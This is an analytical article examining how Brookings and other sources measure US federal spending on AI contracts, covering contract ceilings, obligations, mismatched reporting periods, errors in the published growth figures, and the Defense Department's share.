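In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed a blanket purchase agreement with Palantir for software licences, maintenance and installation across the department. The official record, on HigherGov's *47QTCA24D004L-70RTAC26A00000001*, lists a ceiling of $1 billion. By late May, the department had obligated $104.9 million through orders worth up to $186.2 million. The orders count toward the $1 billion ceiling, so adding the two to get $1.186 billion would count the orders twice.

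Obligations for this purchase equal about 10% of its ceiling and 56% of the potential value of its orders.

The agreement is almost certainly not in the Brookings total. Its description mentions "commercial software licenses" but not AI. It is also too large to fit, because all the non-defense contracts in the 2026 report have a combined potential value of roughly $1 billion, and the Department of Health and Human Services and NASA account for $183 million of that.

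Parent contracts and their orders do not always overlap in the records. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists a $98.5 million research contract with the University of Dayton and values its first order at $0, so adding the two gives the right total. But many other orders on the same list have values in the millions. Brookings may have removed duplicates, but nobody else can check without its list of contracts. The $91.8 billion may therefore include double counting of this kind, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

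The $7.2 billion in obligations could be too low, because a keyword search can find a parent agreement and miss the orders under it. The $91.8 billion is too high for the same reason. Orders could be missed this way for the Army's Vantage platform. Under its data-readiness agreement, a firm called Bytecubed has orders worth up to $35.4 million, and agencies have obligated $12.7 million on them, according to HigherGov's *W52P1J22G0174*. Another firm, Black Cape, received a fully funded order for $7.5 million in May 2025. The description in HigherGov's *W52P1J22G0066-W519TC25F0178* is "Apt, Ea, And Awg Sustainment Team Requirement", so a search for "AI" would not find it.

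At the end of July 2025, the Army agreed to terms under which it and other parts of the Defense Department can buy up to $10 billion of software and services from Palantir. The agreement combines 75 earlier awards into one, according to *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* (Host, 2025). At full value, it would make up 11% of the Brookings total.

Some of that $10 billion presumably covers things the Army was already buying. Suppose the Army had signed 20 of the 75 awards since September 2023, each with a potential value of $30 million. Adding those awards to the new agreement would give $10.6 billion, even if the Army had moved all their remaining work into the new agreement. A count that started after those awards would make the whole $10 billion look like new demand.

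Whether the agreement is in the Brookings data depends on how an officer described it. Dawson and colleagues list Palantir first among the largest vendors by value, but this is only weak evidence that they counted the $10 billion.

### Ceilings that agencies never reach

Agencies also let options lapse. In September 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave BAE Systems a three-year contract for an "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Analytics Platform", worth up to $8.9 million. HigherGov lists the contract as complete with $8.66 million unused, which leaves $250,000 of actual work. It says such balances usually come from options an agency didn't take up. The 2024 report may well have counted the full $8.9 million, because the contract's description includes "Artificial Intelligence" and its date falls in the second batch.

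The Army used little of another contract with "artificial intelligence" in its title, signed in April 2022 for market research and technology scouting. Federal Compass' *SBIR Phase III Single Award IDIQ for Artificial Intelligence* lists an end date of April 2026 and $2.3 million obligated, or 6% of the $40.3 million ceiling.

Contracts outside AI can also fall far short of their spending ceilings. HigherGov lists one such defense contract that closed to new orders in 2014 after using about 10% of its $990 million ceiling.

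If agencies eventually used 10% of the potential value in the 2026 report, they would spend about $9.2 billion, not much more than they have already obligated. But three contracts are far too few to support a forecast. Officials can also raise a contract's ceiling if they need more, so spending on a successful programme could exceed its original potential value.

### The case for reporting potential value

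Obligations are also flawed as a measure because they lag behind agencies' plans. An agency often has money for only one year at a time, so a serious five-year plan can look like a one-year purchase. When the Coastal Survey placed its second order with Tidewater, it could foresee needing the software for three years at $2 million a year, but the first year's obligations would show only $2 million. During rapid growth, counting only obligations could miss much of the spending to come.

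Setting up a contract with a high ceiling also takes some effort, because officials have to define the work, choose vendors and agree on terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Indefinite Delivery, Indefinite Quantity Contracts* (2024), an agency's head must approve in writing any single-vendor IDIQ contract above $100 million. About 56% of the Defense Department's contract dollars in fiscal year 2024 went through indefinite-delivery contracts and similar agreements, so when the department sets one up for AI, it is using a type of contract through which it normally spends money.

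The data-readiness agreements show that Larson and colleagues were right to expect money to follow at least some agreements of this kind. Bytecubed and Black Cape have received about $20 million in obligations between them. The agreements are also evidence that in 2022 the department wanted help testing AI systems and preparing data. A count of obligations would have shown little sign of either.

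Potential value is therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of AI that agencies want to buy and the vendors they might buy from, but a much worse guide to how much they will buy. JAIC originally planned to sign 15 to 25 testing agreements. At $15 million each, 25 agreements would have had a recorded potential value of $375 million. JAIC accepted 79 vendors, which raised the figure to $1.185 billion, but the limit on the testing it could order stayed at $249.5 million.

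## How fast the spending grew

Denford and colleagues found that obligations rose by 966% between the 2024 and 2026 reports, from $675 million to $7.2 billion, and that potential value rose by 1,912%, from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Both percentages are calculated correctly from the totals, but the totals cover periods of different lengths. The 2024 totals also appear to include contracts from the first batch, while the 2026 totals appear to leave out both earlier batches. The percentages therefore don't measure yearly growth or the change from one batch to the next.

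### The periods the batches cover

In the 2026 report, the first batch runs from October 2016 to January 2022 (about 63 months), the second from January 2022 to September 2023 (about 20 months), and the third from September 2023 to March 2026 (about 30 months). If agencies had signed AI contracts at a constant rate, the third batch would be about 50% larger than the second because it covers a longer period.

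Larson and colleagues give different dates. They say the first batch covers the five years up to August 2022 and the second covers the following year. The second batch would then span 12 months instead of 20, so the same amount of money would imply much faster buying.

The later dates seem more likely to be right, for three reasons. First, the earliest AI contract in the data took effect in October 2016, so "five years" fits an end date of January 2022 better than August 2022, when almost six years had passed. Second, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's agreements, which probably account for most of the second batch's potential value, date from early 2022, so that batch could include them only if it began around then. Third, complete data up to August 2022 would have been hard to get before Edwards (2022) reported the results on 23 September 2022, in *Brookings Institution Issues Analysis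 of Federal AI Spending*. Defense records are subject to a 90-day delay, which *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities* attributes to the need to reduce risks to military operations, so the newest ones outsiders could see that day were from late June.

The same delay may shorten the third batch. If Leadership Connect extracted its data at the end of March 2026, the defense records would stop around the end of December 2025, leaving about 27 months of defense contracts instead of 30. The calculated yearly rate for defense would then be about a tenth higher.

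On either set of dates, the batches do not correspond to single years, though readers have assumed they do. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* reported that "yearly spending" on AI rose from $355 million in the year to August 2022 to $4.6 billion a year later. Those figures are potential value, not spending, and the first covers at least five years. The mistake is understandable, because Larson and colleagues wrote of a "1200% one-year increase". Denford and colleagues similarly call their latest totals "the 2026 budget", although the totals come from 30 months of contracts, about 22 of them before the AI Action Plan.

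### Old contracts in the 2024 totals

The 2024 report lists more defense contracts than the second batch contains, which suggests that some of its figures are running totals. Brookings' June 2026 article supports this, because its figure of 961 contracts for 2024 is the sum of the first batch's 472 and the second batch's 489.

The dollar amounts also fit a running total. Larson and colleagues attribute $383 million of obligations on new contracts to sectors 54 and 51. If the full $675 million were new, the other $292 million would have to come from the three remaining industry codes that the new contracts used. That is hard to believe, because all the codes other than 54 and 51 had only $37 million between them in the first batch. If the $675 million is a running total, new obligations would be $414 million, and the three codes would need to account for only $31 million.

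This makes $414 million the better estimate of new obligations in the second batch. The estimate is still uncertain because it doesn't resolve the conflict with potential value, where the unfunded contracts account for almost the whole total.

The 2026 figures seem to cover new contracts only. Denford and colleagues describe three separate sets of contracts, the latest covering September 2023 to March 2026. NASA's count also fell, from 115 in the 2024 report to 71 in the 2026 report, and a running total can't fall unless someone removes contracts from it.

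Someone may have removed NASA's 56 contracts with AI Solutions from the first batch, though. That would leave 59 of the 115, and a running total of 71 would then be possible if NASA had signed 12 more. Two other details suggest a running total. The June article lists 472, 961 and 1,743 in sequence as the "total number of contracts", which makes little sense if the first two are running totals and the third isn't. The article also says the Smithsonian is missing from the 2026 list because its only contract appears to have been cancelled. If the list covered only new contracts, the Smithsonian would drop out just by not signing another one.

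The main estimate below treats all $7.2 billion as new, because the authors' description of their data is probably the best guide. If the total does include the earlier contracts, they would account for only $675 million of it.

### Growth per year

Obligations on new contracts rose about 17-fold, from $414 million in the second batch to $7.2 billion in the third. The published increase is smaller, at 966%, because old contracts inflate its starting total. But the third batch covers 30 months and the second only 20. Per year, obligations on new contracts rose by about 1,060%, from about $248 million to $2.88 billion.

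The published 966% is close to this figure mostly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. Including old contracts in the starting total understated growth, while ignoring the longer third period overstated it.

The 2024 report's dates place the second batch's $414 million within a single year, which gives a rise of about 600%. Other assumptions give the following results.

| Assumption about the totals | Length of the second batch | Second batch, obligations per year | Third batch, obligations per year | Rise |
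|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2024 total includes earlier contracts | 20 months | $248 million | $2.88 billion | 1,060% |
| Only the 2024 total includes earlier contracts | 12 months | $414 million | $2.88 billion | 600% |
| Both totals include earlier contracts | 20 months | $248 million | $2.61 billion | 950% |
| Both totals include earlier contracts | 12 months | $414 million | $2.61 billion | 530% |
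| Neither total includes earlier contracts | 20 months | $405 million | $2.88 billion | 610% |
| Neither total includes earlier contracts | 12 months | $675 million | $2.88 billion | 330% |

All six rows also depend on the assumption that it is fair to divide a batch's obligations by the number of months in which agencies signed the contracts. This favours the longer batch because agencies keep adding money to a contract after signing it, and they had up to 30 months to do so for contracts in the third batch before the count. Tidewater's second order, for example, grew from $1.5 million to $4 million in about a year, so an early count would make it look much smaller.

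In an extreme case, agencies would obligate nothing on signing, then add money to each contract at a steady pace until the end of the batch. Obligations would then grow with the square of the batch's length. With no change in how agencies bought AI, a 30-month batch would have 2.25 times the obligations of a 20-month batch and 6.25 times those of a 12-month batch. Removing this effect from the 17-fold rise leaves an increase of about 670% with the 2026 report's dates, or about 180% with the 2024 report's.

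Real contracts usually receive a good part of their money at the start, so the true figures should be higher than these. The second count may also have taken place some months after its period ended, which would have given those contracts more time to receive money and made the correction smaller.

Most of the rise came from more money per contract. The average amount obligated per contract rose nearly fivefold, from about $850,000 in the second batch to $4.1 million in the third. The second batch's average is low partly because 251 of its 489 contracts had no money obligated. The number of new contracts grew more slowly, from about 24 a month to 58, or from 41 a month if the second batch covered only a year. If the third batch's 1,743 contracts are a running total, only 782 of them are new, or 26 a month. That would be little growth from 24 a month, or a fall from 41.

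The same calculation for potential value gives a rise of about 1,360% with the 2026 report's dates and 770% with the 2024 report's, if the 2024 total again includes the first batch. These figures are much less reliable than the ones for obligations. If the second batch counted shared limits repeatedly, its new potential value was closer to $1.3 billion than $4.2 billion, which would make the growth look about three times as large. If the third batch has the same fault, the growth could be far smaller. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without the list of contracts.

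### Errors in the published percentages

Several of the other growth figures in the series don't match the dollar amounts printed beside them.

| Change | Published rise | Recalculated rise |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department potential value, 2022 to 2024 ($269 million to $4.32 billion) | 1,568% | 1,507% |
| Defense Department potential value, 2024 to 2026 ($4.32 billion to $90.7 billion) | 1,605% | about 2,000% |
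| Health and Human Services potential value, 2024 to 2026 ($27 million to $138 million) | 448% | 411% |
| All obligations, 2024 to 2026, as given in the June article ($355 million to $7.2 billion) | 966% | 1,928% |

The second row is the most serious of these errors because it understates growth for the department that holds nearly all of the potential value. It also contradicts the report's finding that the department's share of potential value rose from 95% to 98.9%. For that share to rise, the department's contracts must have grown faster than the 1,912% for the government as a whole. Growth of 1,605% would have brought their potential value to only about $74 billion, or 80% of the total.

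The 1,605% may be left over from an earlier comparison, since the department's potential value in 2024 was about 1,607% of its value in 2022, and rounding could explain the difference. Neither of Denford and colleagues' headline growth rates is 1,600%, so they seem to have used the 1,605% again in the report's closing forecast, where they say they may not see "1,600% growth" next time.

The error for Health and Human Services is too large to be rounding, but it involves little money and doesn't change the direction of the trend. The June article started from the wrong figure, but Dawson and colleagues paired the 966% with the correct figure in their IBM blog post. They also repeated the 1,605%.

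### Industry figures carried over from 2024

In the 2026 report's discussion of industries, Denford and colleagues repeat four dollar figures that Larson and colleagues gave for the second batch in the 2024 report. The figures are obligations of $366 million for new contracts in sector 54 and $17 million in sector 51, with potential values of $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion, respectively. The obligations add up to about 5% of the total in the 2026 report, and the potential values to less than 5%. Yet Denford and colleagues write that the two sectors "represent 98% of the federal AI spending".

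The 98% probably also comes from the second batch. The two sectors had $4.13 billion of potential value in that batch, which is 98% of the $4.21 billion left after subtracting the first batch from the 2024 total. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, it is further evidence that the 2024 total was cumulative.

These figures can't support the claim that the type of spending has "remained relatively constant" up to 2026. They don't support it for the earlier period either, since sector 51 went from about 1% of potential value in the first batch to just over half in the second. Dawson and colleagues still use the 98% to argue that the market is growing "within a narrow band" of technical and advisory services, with consequences for the federal workforce and the variety of vendors. They may be right, but they would need the 2026 figures to show it.

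### The restated first batch

The baseline also changed between the first two reports. In 2022, Brookings counted 663 contracts and put sector 54 alone at over $1 billion. It put manufacturing at less than $7 million, or 0.5% of the total, which implies a total of up to $1.4 billion. In 2024, it reported the first batch as 472 contracts with a potential value of $355 million. Larson and colleagues don't explain the difference.

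Removing the 159 contracts that had no dollar value would explain most of the fall in number. That would leave 504, and dropping another 32 would explain the rest. But those 32 would need to have been worth more than $20 million each, on average, to account for the missing money. This is possible, because the largest contract in the 2022 report was worth $192 million. Alternatively, the original total may have counted some money twice.

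The restatement has a large effect on growth between 2022 and 2024. Adding $4.2 billion of new potential value to $355 million is a rise of almost 1,200%, the increase Larson and colleagues reported. Adding it to $1 billion would be a rise of about 420%. The effect on later growth is smaller. The estimate of $414 million in new obligations depends on subtracting the first batch's $261 million, which is still valid if both totals come from the restated data.

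### The growth claims that survive

The claim that obligations grew very fast still holds despite all of this, at least for contracts that mention AI. Comparing the midpoints of the periods covered by the batches gives a yearly growth rate. The third batch's midpoint is December 2024. With the 2026 report's dates, the second batch's midpoint is November 2022, and the yearly rate of obligations rose almost 12-fold in the 25 months between them. With the 2024 report's dates, it rose 7-fold in 22 months. In both cases the rate roughly tripled every year, so the dispute over dates matters much less than the gap between 600% and 1,060% suggests.

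Brookings says that federal AI spending is increasing faster than in the rest of the world. The article exaggerates the difference by comparing a 966% rise between two multi-year totals with a 44% rise in a single year, but its conclusion still looks right for growth rates. Gartner (2026), a research company, forecast in May that worldwide AI spending would grow by 47% in 2026, to $2.59 trillion, and raised this to 49.5% in September, according to IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026). A tripling of federal spending would be a 200% rise. Even with the extreme correction for contract age and the 2024 report's dates, federal obligations grew by about 75% a year. Their growth falls below the worldwide rate only if one also assumes that the whole $675 million was new, which lowers it to about 34% a year.

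The comparison is loose, however. Gartner expects infrastructure such as servers and chips to account for over 45% of worldwide spending, with technology vendors driving that investment. Its total also includes the United States, so it doesn't show spending in the rest of the world alone, let alone spending by other governments. And federal buying started from a very small base. The obligations in the Brookings data, $2.88 billion a year, equal about 0.1% of Gartner's forecast for 2026.

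The data don't show that growth has sped up, although the published increases, from over 150% to 966%, give that impression. The first figure is low because it compares a five-year total with the same total plus one new batch. With the 2026 report's dates, yearly obligations rose by about 400% from the first batch to the second and then by 1,060%. With the 2024 report's dates, they rose by about 690% and then by 600%, which would be a slight slowdown.

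The 1,912% rise in potential value is the weakest of the headline claims, because the percentage depends too heavily on how officials recorded ceilings to be a measure of growth. Potential value almost certainly rose a great deal, since $91.8 billion is far above the earlier totals.

Some of the growth in obligations may also come from officials writing "AI" in more of their descriptions. In a separate count, GovWin found that AI obligations grew by only 6% over fiscal years 2022 to 2024. That period ended in September 2024, about a year into the third batch's 30 months, so the two results are compatible if most of the increase came later.

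## How other counts of federal AI spending compare

Other organisations' estimates of federal AI spending for 2022 to 2024 differ from Brookings's in both size and growth. GovWin found $5.6 billion of obligations in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, or about $1.9 billion a year, with little growth. New obligations in the second Brookings batch, which falls almost entirely within those years, come to about $250 million a year.

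### Who else has counted

GovWin belongs to Deltek, a company that sells market research to firms bidding for federal work. Its analysts search the federal procurement database for obligations that match a broad list of keywords. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Landscape, 2023* (2022), which covers fiscal 2019 to 2021, counts automation, augmented reality and virtual reality as well as machine learning. It includes a $10 million order for autonomous surveillance towers on the border. The total was about $1.8 billion, 65% of it for research and development.

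Deltek's totals vary from one edition to the next by more than spending could have. Its total was $1.8 billion for fiscal 2019 to 2021, $7.7 billion for fiscal 2020 to 2022 (Edwards 2023, in *Deltek Report*), and $4.8 billion for fiscal 2021 to 2023. All three periods include fiscal 2021, and Deltek published a growth rate with each total. Assuming steady growth where necessary, the three editions imply spending of roughly $0.8 billion, $2.5 billion and $1.3 billion for that year. Old contract records don't change that much, so the analysts almost certainly changed their keywords or their method. The 6% growth figure avoids this problem because it compares years within one edition, but a different keyword list could have given a total very different from $5.6 billion.

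The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, gives the largest total, about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024. Grants account for $15.9 billion of this, and they mainly support research rather than purchases for the government's own use. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation each provided roughly 40% of the grant money in 2024. Contracts come to $3.9 billion, and other transaction agreements to about $650 million.

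Stanford's analysts count money on an award only from when AI-related activity first appears in it. If the Coastal Survey had used its Tidewater contract for ordinary mapping for two years before ordering any image recognition, Stanford's analysts would leave out those two years. The Brookings rule would count the whole contract or none of it. Stanford's analysts also adjust for early deobligations that could distort the trend.

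Stanford's cumulative figures imply contract obligations of $0.70 billion in 2021, $0.58 billion in 2022, $0.64 billion in 2023 and $0.69 billion in 2024, so contracts didn't grow over those three years. Grants tripled over the same period, from about $1.7 billion to $5.05 billion. On Stanford's figures, then, federal funding for AI grew quickly before 2025, but almost entirely through grants, which Brookings doesn't count.

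CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the data company Govini to find contracts that explicitly mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. They found 806, worth about $536 million since 2005, with over half of that money from 2022. CSET thought the figure was probably too low because it left out purchases in which AI was only one component or wasn't named in the recorded text.

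Bloomberg Government's undated *Artificial Intelligence Market Profile* reports $8.4 billion over four fiscal years, or about $2.1 billion a year, which is close to GovWin's rate.

| Count | Source data | What it includes | Period | Total | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, second batch | Contracts from Leadership Connect | "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description | January 2022 to September 2023 | About $414 million obligated | Up about 400% a year from the first batch |
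| Brookings, third batch | Contracts from Leadership Connect | Same rule | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion obligated | Yearly rate up about 1,060% from the second batch |
| GovWin | Federal procurement database | Contracts matching a broad keyword list | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | $5.6 billion obligated | Up 6%, with a peak in 2023 |
| Stanford HAI | Federal procurement database | Contracts, grants and other transaction agreements, from the first sign of AI | 2013 to 2024 | $20.4 billion, of which $3.9 billion in contracts | Contracts flat since 2021, grants tripled |
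| CSET | Govini's contract data | Explicit mention of AI or machine learning | 2005 to early 2023 | $536 million | Over half in 2022 |
| Bloomberg Government | Federal procurement | AI technology | Four fiscal years | $8.4 billion | "Rapid growth" |

Only the Brookings figures run past 2024. Deltek's *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (October 2025) uses the same three fiscal years as Deltek's earlier work.

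### Why Brookings found so much less in 2022 and 2023

The difference in dates explains almost none of the gap. At GovWin's average rate, agencies would have obligated about $3.1 billion over the 20 months the second batch covers, compared with $414 million in the Brookings data.

The age of the contracts doesn't explain much of the gap either. GovWin counts all the money obligated in a year, including money added to contracts signed long before, while each Brookings batch includes only contracts from its own period. This could lower Brookings's figure for the second batch, but it can't have much effect on the first, which goes back to the earliest AI contract in the data. The gap is about as wide in the first batch, where Brookings counts $261 million over more than five years and Deltek counts about $1.8 billion for fiscal 2019 to 2021 alone.

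The choice of keywords matters more. CSET's rule is close to the Brookings rule, and so are its results. CSET counts less than $268 million up to the end of 2021 and more than that in 2022, while Brookings counts $261 million up to January 2022 and then about $250 million a year. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the first Brookings batch included spacecraft software from AI Solutions, and the match is looser if that batch really ran until August 2022. Still, two teams that required an explicit mention of AI but used different data suppliers both found hundreds of millions of dollars and a jump in 2022.

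CSET's result also suggests that adding "machine learning" to the Brookings search would not close the gap. Deltek's list covers much more than machine learning. Of the $319 million rise in its yearly figure between fiscal 2019 and 2021, $153 million came from automation, augmented reality and virtual reality. Its later data on small businesses include an $8 million award for robotic process automation, software that carries out routine clerical steps. Much of that software follows fixed rules, and many people wouldn't call it AI.

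The biggest cause of the difference is probably how each count treats orders. GovWin reports that $3.5 billion of the $5.6 billion it counted went through Alliant 2, a GSA contract that agencies across government use to order IT services. Another $1.0 billion went through IAC MAC, a Defense Department contract for research and analysis. Both are general-purpose contracts, so a search for "AI" would probably find these purchases only if the descriptions of the individual orders mentioned AI.

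GovWin's analysts attribute the 2023 peak in their figures to additional orders for defense programmes, particularly "Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services" and "JAIC Warfighter Decision Support". If the official descriptions are worded like these names, the Brookings search would have missed both programmes, even though the second belonged to an office set up specifically for AI.

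Agencies can save time by buying AI through existing contracts. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they used an existing contract for a disaster-planning tool because they would have missed key deadlines if they had awarded a new one. But the existing contract's terms didn't let them require the vendor to test improvements after the award.

Without orders placed through Alliant 2 and IAC MAC, GovWin's total would be $1.1 billion, or about $370 million a year. The second Brookings batch comes to between $250 million and $410 million a year, depending on which of its published dates are right. This is consistent with the Brookings data missing most orders on general-purpose contracts, either because Leadership Connect didn't supply them or because the search didn't match them.

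But the $4.5 billion that GovWin reports for those two contracts looks too high by at least $800 million. Deltek attributes $1.97 billion of the $5.6 billion to small businesses, which leaves about $3.6 billion for larger firms. Nearly all of the $4.5 billion would have had to go to those larger firms, because neither Alliant 2 nor IAC MAC is among the five shared contracts that small businesses used most, and even the top one, a NASA contract, accounted for only $158 million. Subtracting about $3.6 billion instead would leave GovWin with around $660 million a year. The gap would then be much smaller than before, but the broader keywords would still have to account for a good part of it.

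### The effect on the growth rate

If the second batch missed most AI purchases, the growth between the second and third batches may be partly due to a more complete search.

The other counts make this more plausible, because they leave little room for growth before 2025. GovWin's total peaked in 2023, so its fiscal 2024 figure can't be more than about $1.9 billion. Even if the Brookings contracts accounted for all of that, the other $5.3 billion in the third batch would have to come from the following 18 months, at $3.5 billion a year, almost double GovWin's 2024 total. Stanford's figures imply a much sharper increase. For them and the Brookings figures both to be right, contract obligations in 2025 and early 2026 would need to be six or seven times their 2024 rate.

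Some of that increase is probably real. Chatbots and similar tools became far more useful over this period, and the administration was pressing agencies to adopt AI. But the average obligation per contract in the third batch, $4.1 million, is far above the $1.2 million average in Stanford HAI's data. A few large IT contracts whose descriptions now mention AI could account for much of the difference.

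The growth rate depends heavily on the baseline. The rise from GovWin's $1.9 billion a year to the third batch's $2.9 billion a year is about 54%, not 1,060%. The 54% is surely too low, because it compares a broad count at the start with a narrow one at the end. But 1,060% is probably too high as a measure of how fast agencies' AI buying grew, even if it is about right for contracts that mention AI.

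### Budget requests

Figures from budget requests are often far larger than any count of contracts. A request is the president's proposal to Congress for a coming fiscal year, which Congress can change or reject. The money Congress approves can pay for salaries, government laboratories and grants as well as contracts, and agencies may take several years to obligate it.

Deltek has used keywords to search both budget requests and contracts. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* found $20.9 billion requested for defense programmes related to AI and machine learning. In Deltek's count of contracts, the Defense Department's obligations averaged about $1.3 billion a year, or one-sixteenth as much. The budget search counts whole programmes, so most of the $20.9 billion presumably pays for things other than AI.

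Budget requests are hard to compare even with each other. For fiscal 2026, the Defense Department asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The magazine called this a record, although it is well below Deltek's figure for the year before. The $13.4 billion was the department's first dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy, and $9.4 billion of it was for aerial drones.

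The request for fiscal 2027 is much bigger. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mostly government-owned computing centers, plus portable computing equipment for use in the field. It also lists $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are classified, and $500 million for projects to speed up the use of AI in areas such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. A separate $53.6 billion would go to drones and defenses against them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* puts the total for AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion and describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment.

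That $46 billion would be more than six times the total agencies obligated in the third Brookings batch. Congress now looks unlikely to provide it, at least in the form the department proposed. The money is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass separately from its annual spending bills. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

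Senators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their draft of the regular defense bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Golden Dome, a missile-defense programme, takes $9.4 billion of this, and munitions probably take a large share of the rest, leaving little room for a $46 billion AI project.

Civilian agencies have asked for far less. Deltek's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists requests of $202 million from the Environmental Protection Agency, for work such as writing rules and sorting public comments, and $166 million from the FBI. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention requested $45 million for detecting biological threats, but that amount also covers genomics and laboratory tests. The Department of Labor requested $8 million.

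Appropriations specifically for AI are a better guide than requests. GAO reported in April 2026 that Congress had recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government. But agencies can also buy AI with general funds, as the Coastal Survey did, so they can spend more than that.

### All federal contracts, and private investment

AI is a very small part of what the government buys. Agencies obligated $808 billion on unclassified contracts in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). The third Brookings batch, at $2.9 billion a year, equals 0.36% of that. GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) puts the total at $793 billion, which gives about the same percentage.

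GovWin's yearly rate was about seven and a half times that of the second Brookings batch. Even if the third batch missed purchases on the same scale, AI would make up less than 3% of federal contract obligations. The $91.8 billion in potential value isn't comparable with one year's obligations, so dividing it by the $808 billion, which gives 11%, doesn't measure AI's share.

The share may be lower still for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Government projected contract spending would pass $1 trillion for the first time. An AI total of $2.9 billion would be 0.29% of $1 trillion. The final contract figure was not yet available in early December because of the delay in defense records. But AI obligations in fiscal 2026 could be well above $2.9 billion, since that figure is an average over a period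 of growth.

Comparisons with other governments are harder. Stanford HAI puts European countries' AI contracts at about $3.7 billion for 2013 to 2024, close to the $3.9 billion for the United States. But it presents the two separately because European records of long-term purchasing agreements typically show spending limits instead of actual spending.

Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, also according to Stanford HAI. That is about 100 times the yearly obligations in the third Brookings batch, and 14 times all the federal AI money that Stanford's analysts found over 12 years. Investors fund the building of AI companies, while agencies mostly buy products and services, so comparing federal spending with AI companies' sales would better show how much the government matters to them as a customer.

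## The Defense Department's share

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of the contracts in the 2026 report, and Denford and colleagues write that all other agencies "effectively became a rounding error". But the department has only about 76% of the contracts by number, or 1,319 of 1,743. The report's text doesn't give the department's share of the money obligated, which would be the best measure of who is buying AI now.

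The Defense Department must account for at least 85% of the $7.2 billion obligated, because all the civilian contracts together have a potential value of roughly $1 billion. If civilian agencies had obligated half of that potential value, as they had in the 2024 report, the Defense Department's share would be about 93%.

| Defense Department's share of | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |
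| Number of contracts | 54% | 68% | 76% |
| Money obligated | 73% | 83% | At least 85% |

The shares of obligations for 2022 and 2024 are based on TIME's figures for the department. All three rows rise, but the 2024 column appears to include the first batch. In the second batch alone, the department seems to have signed 403 of 489 contracts, or 82%, so its share by number probably fell in the third batch, while its share by potential value kept rising.

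The Defense Department accounts for 76% of the contracts but 98.9% of their potential value because its contracts are larger on average. The average defense contract has a potential value of $69 million, compared with about $2.4 million for the average civilian one. A few very large contracts could produce this difference. If 1,310 of the department's contracts were the size of the average civilian contract, nine more with ceilings just under $10 billion each would make up the rest of the department's total. The Army's agreement with Palantir is about that size, with a ceiling of $10 billion.

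A high contract ceiling can give an agency a large share of potential value even if it buys no more than other agencies. Suppose the Coastal Survey and another agency have each obligated $4 million for image-recognition software, the Coastal Survey under its contract with Tidewater, which has a $40 million ceiling, and the other agency under a contract for exactly $4 million. Each has half of the obligations, but the Coastal Survey has 91% of the potential value.

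Inflated ceilings alone don't account for the department's lead, however. If nine-tenths of its potential value came from double counting, it would still hold about 90% of the total.

The Defense Department has a smaller share in GovWin's broader count, at 72% of AI obligations in fiscal 2022 to 2024, or $4.0 billion of $5.6 billion. Civilian agencies obligated the remaining $1.6 billion, which is more than the maximum value of all the civilian contracts in the 2026 report, roughly $1 billion. GovWin's keywords cover ordinary automation, which may inflate the civilian figure, but the Brookings search probably also misses a good deal of civilian AI. For example, Denford and colleagues list the Executive Office of the President as new in 2026, but GovWin found that it was already funding AI in fiscal 2023.

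GovWin also found that civilian obligations grew by 20% over the three years, while defense obligations grew by 1%. Obligations nearly tripled at the Treasury and more than doubled at the Department of Homeland Security. This growth is hard to reconcile with the 2026 report's description of civilian spending as "almost an afterthought".

### The civilian agencies

Among the civilian agencies that Brookings names in its June article, the Department of Commerce has the most potential contract value, at $197 million, followed by the Department of Health and Human Services at $138 million and NASA at $45 million. Denford and colleagues rank agencies by number of contracts instead, which puts Health and Human Services second and NASA third, after defense.

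Together these three agencies hold $380 million, which leaves more than $600 million for the other 24. Some of those have very little, such as the Department of the Interior with $1.5 million, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with $890,000 and the National Archives with $110,000.

Small totals like these don't necessarily mean that an agency makes little use of AI. In a separate study of AI adoption, Brookings analysed three years of civilian agencies' AI inventories, which listed 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The 2025 total was 69% higher than the 2024 total, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. The number of participating agencies rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025.

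The 2026 spending report has 424 civilian contracts, so agencies listed more than eight uses per contract. Health and Human Services had 134 contracts and about 445 uses, calculated from the study's percentages.

Clearer instructions from the White House budget office probably explain some of the fivefold increase in reported uses. The lists are also inconsistent. Some agencies included statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Where the inventories give a project's stage, nearly 60% of the uses were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

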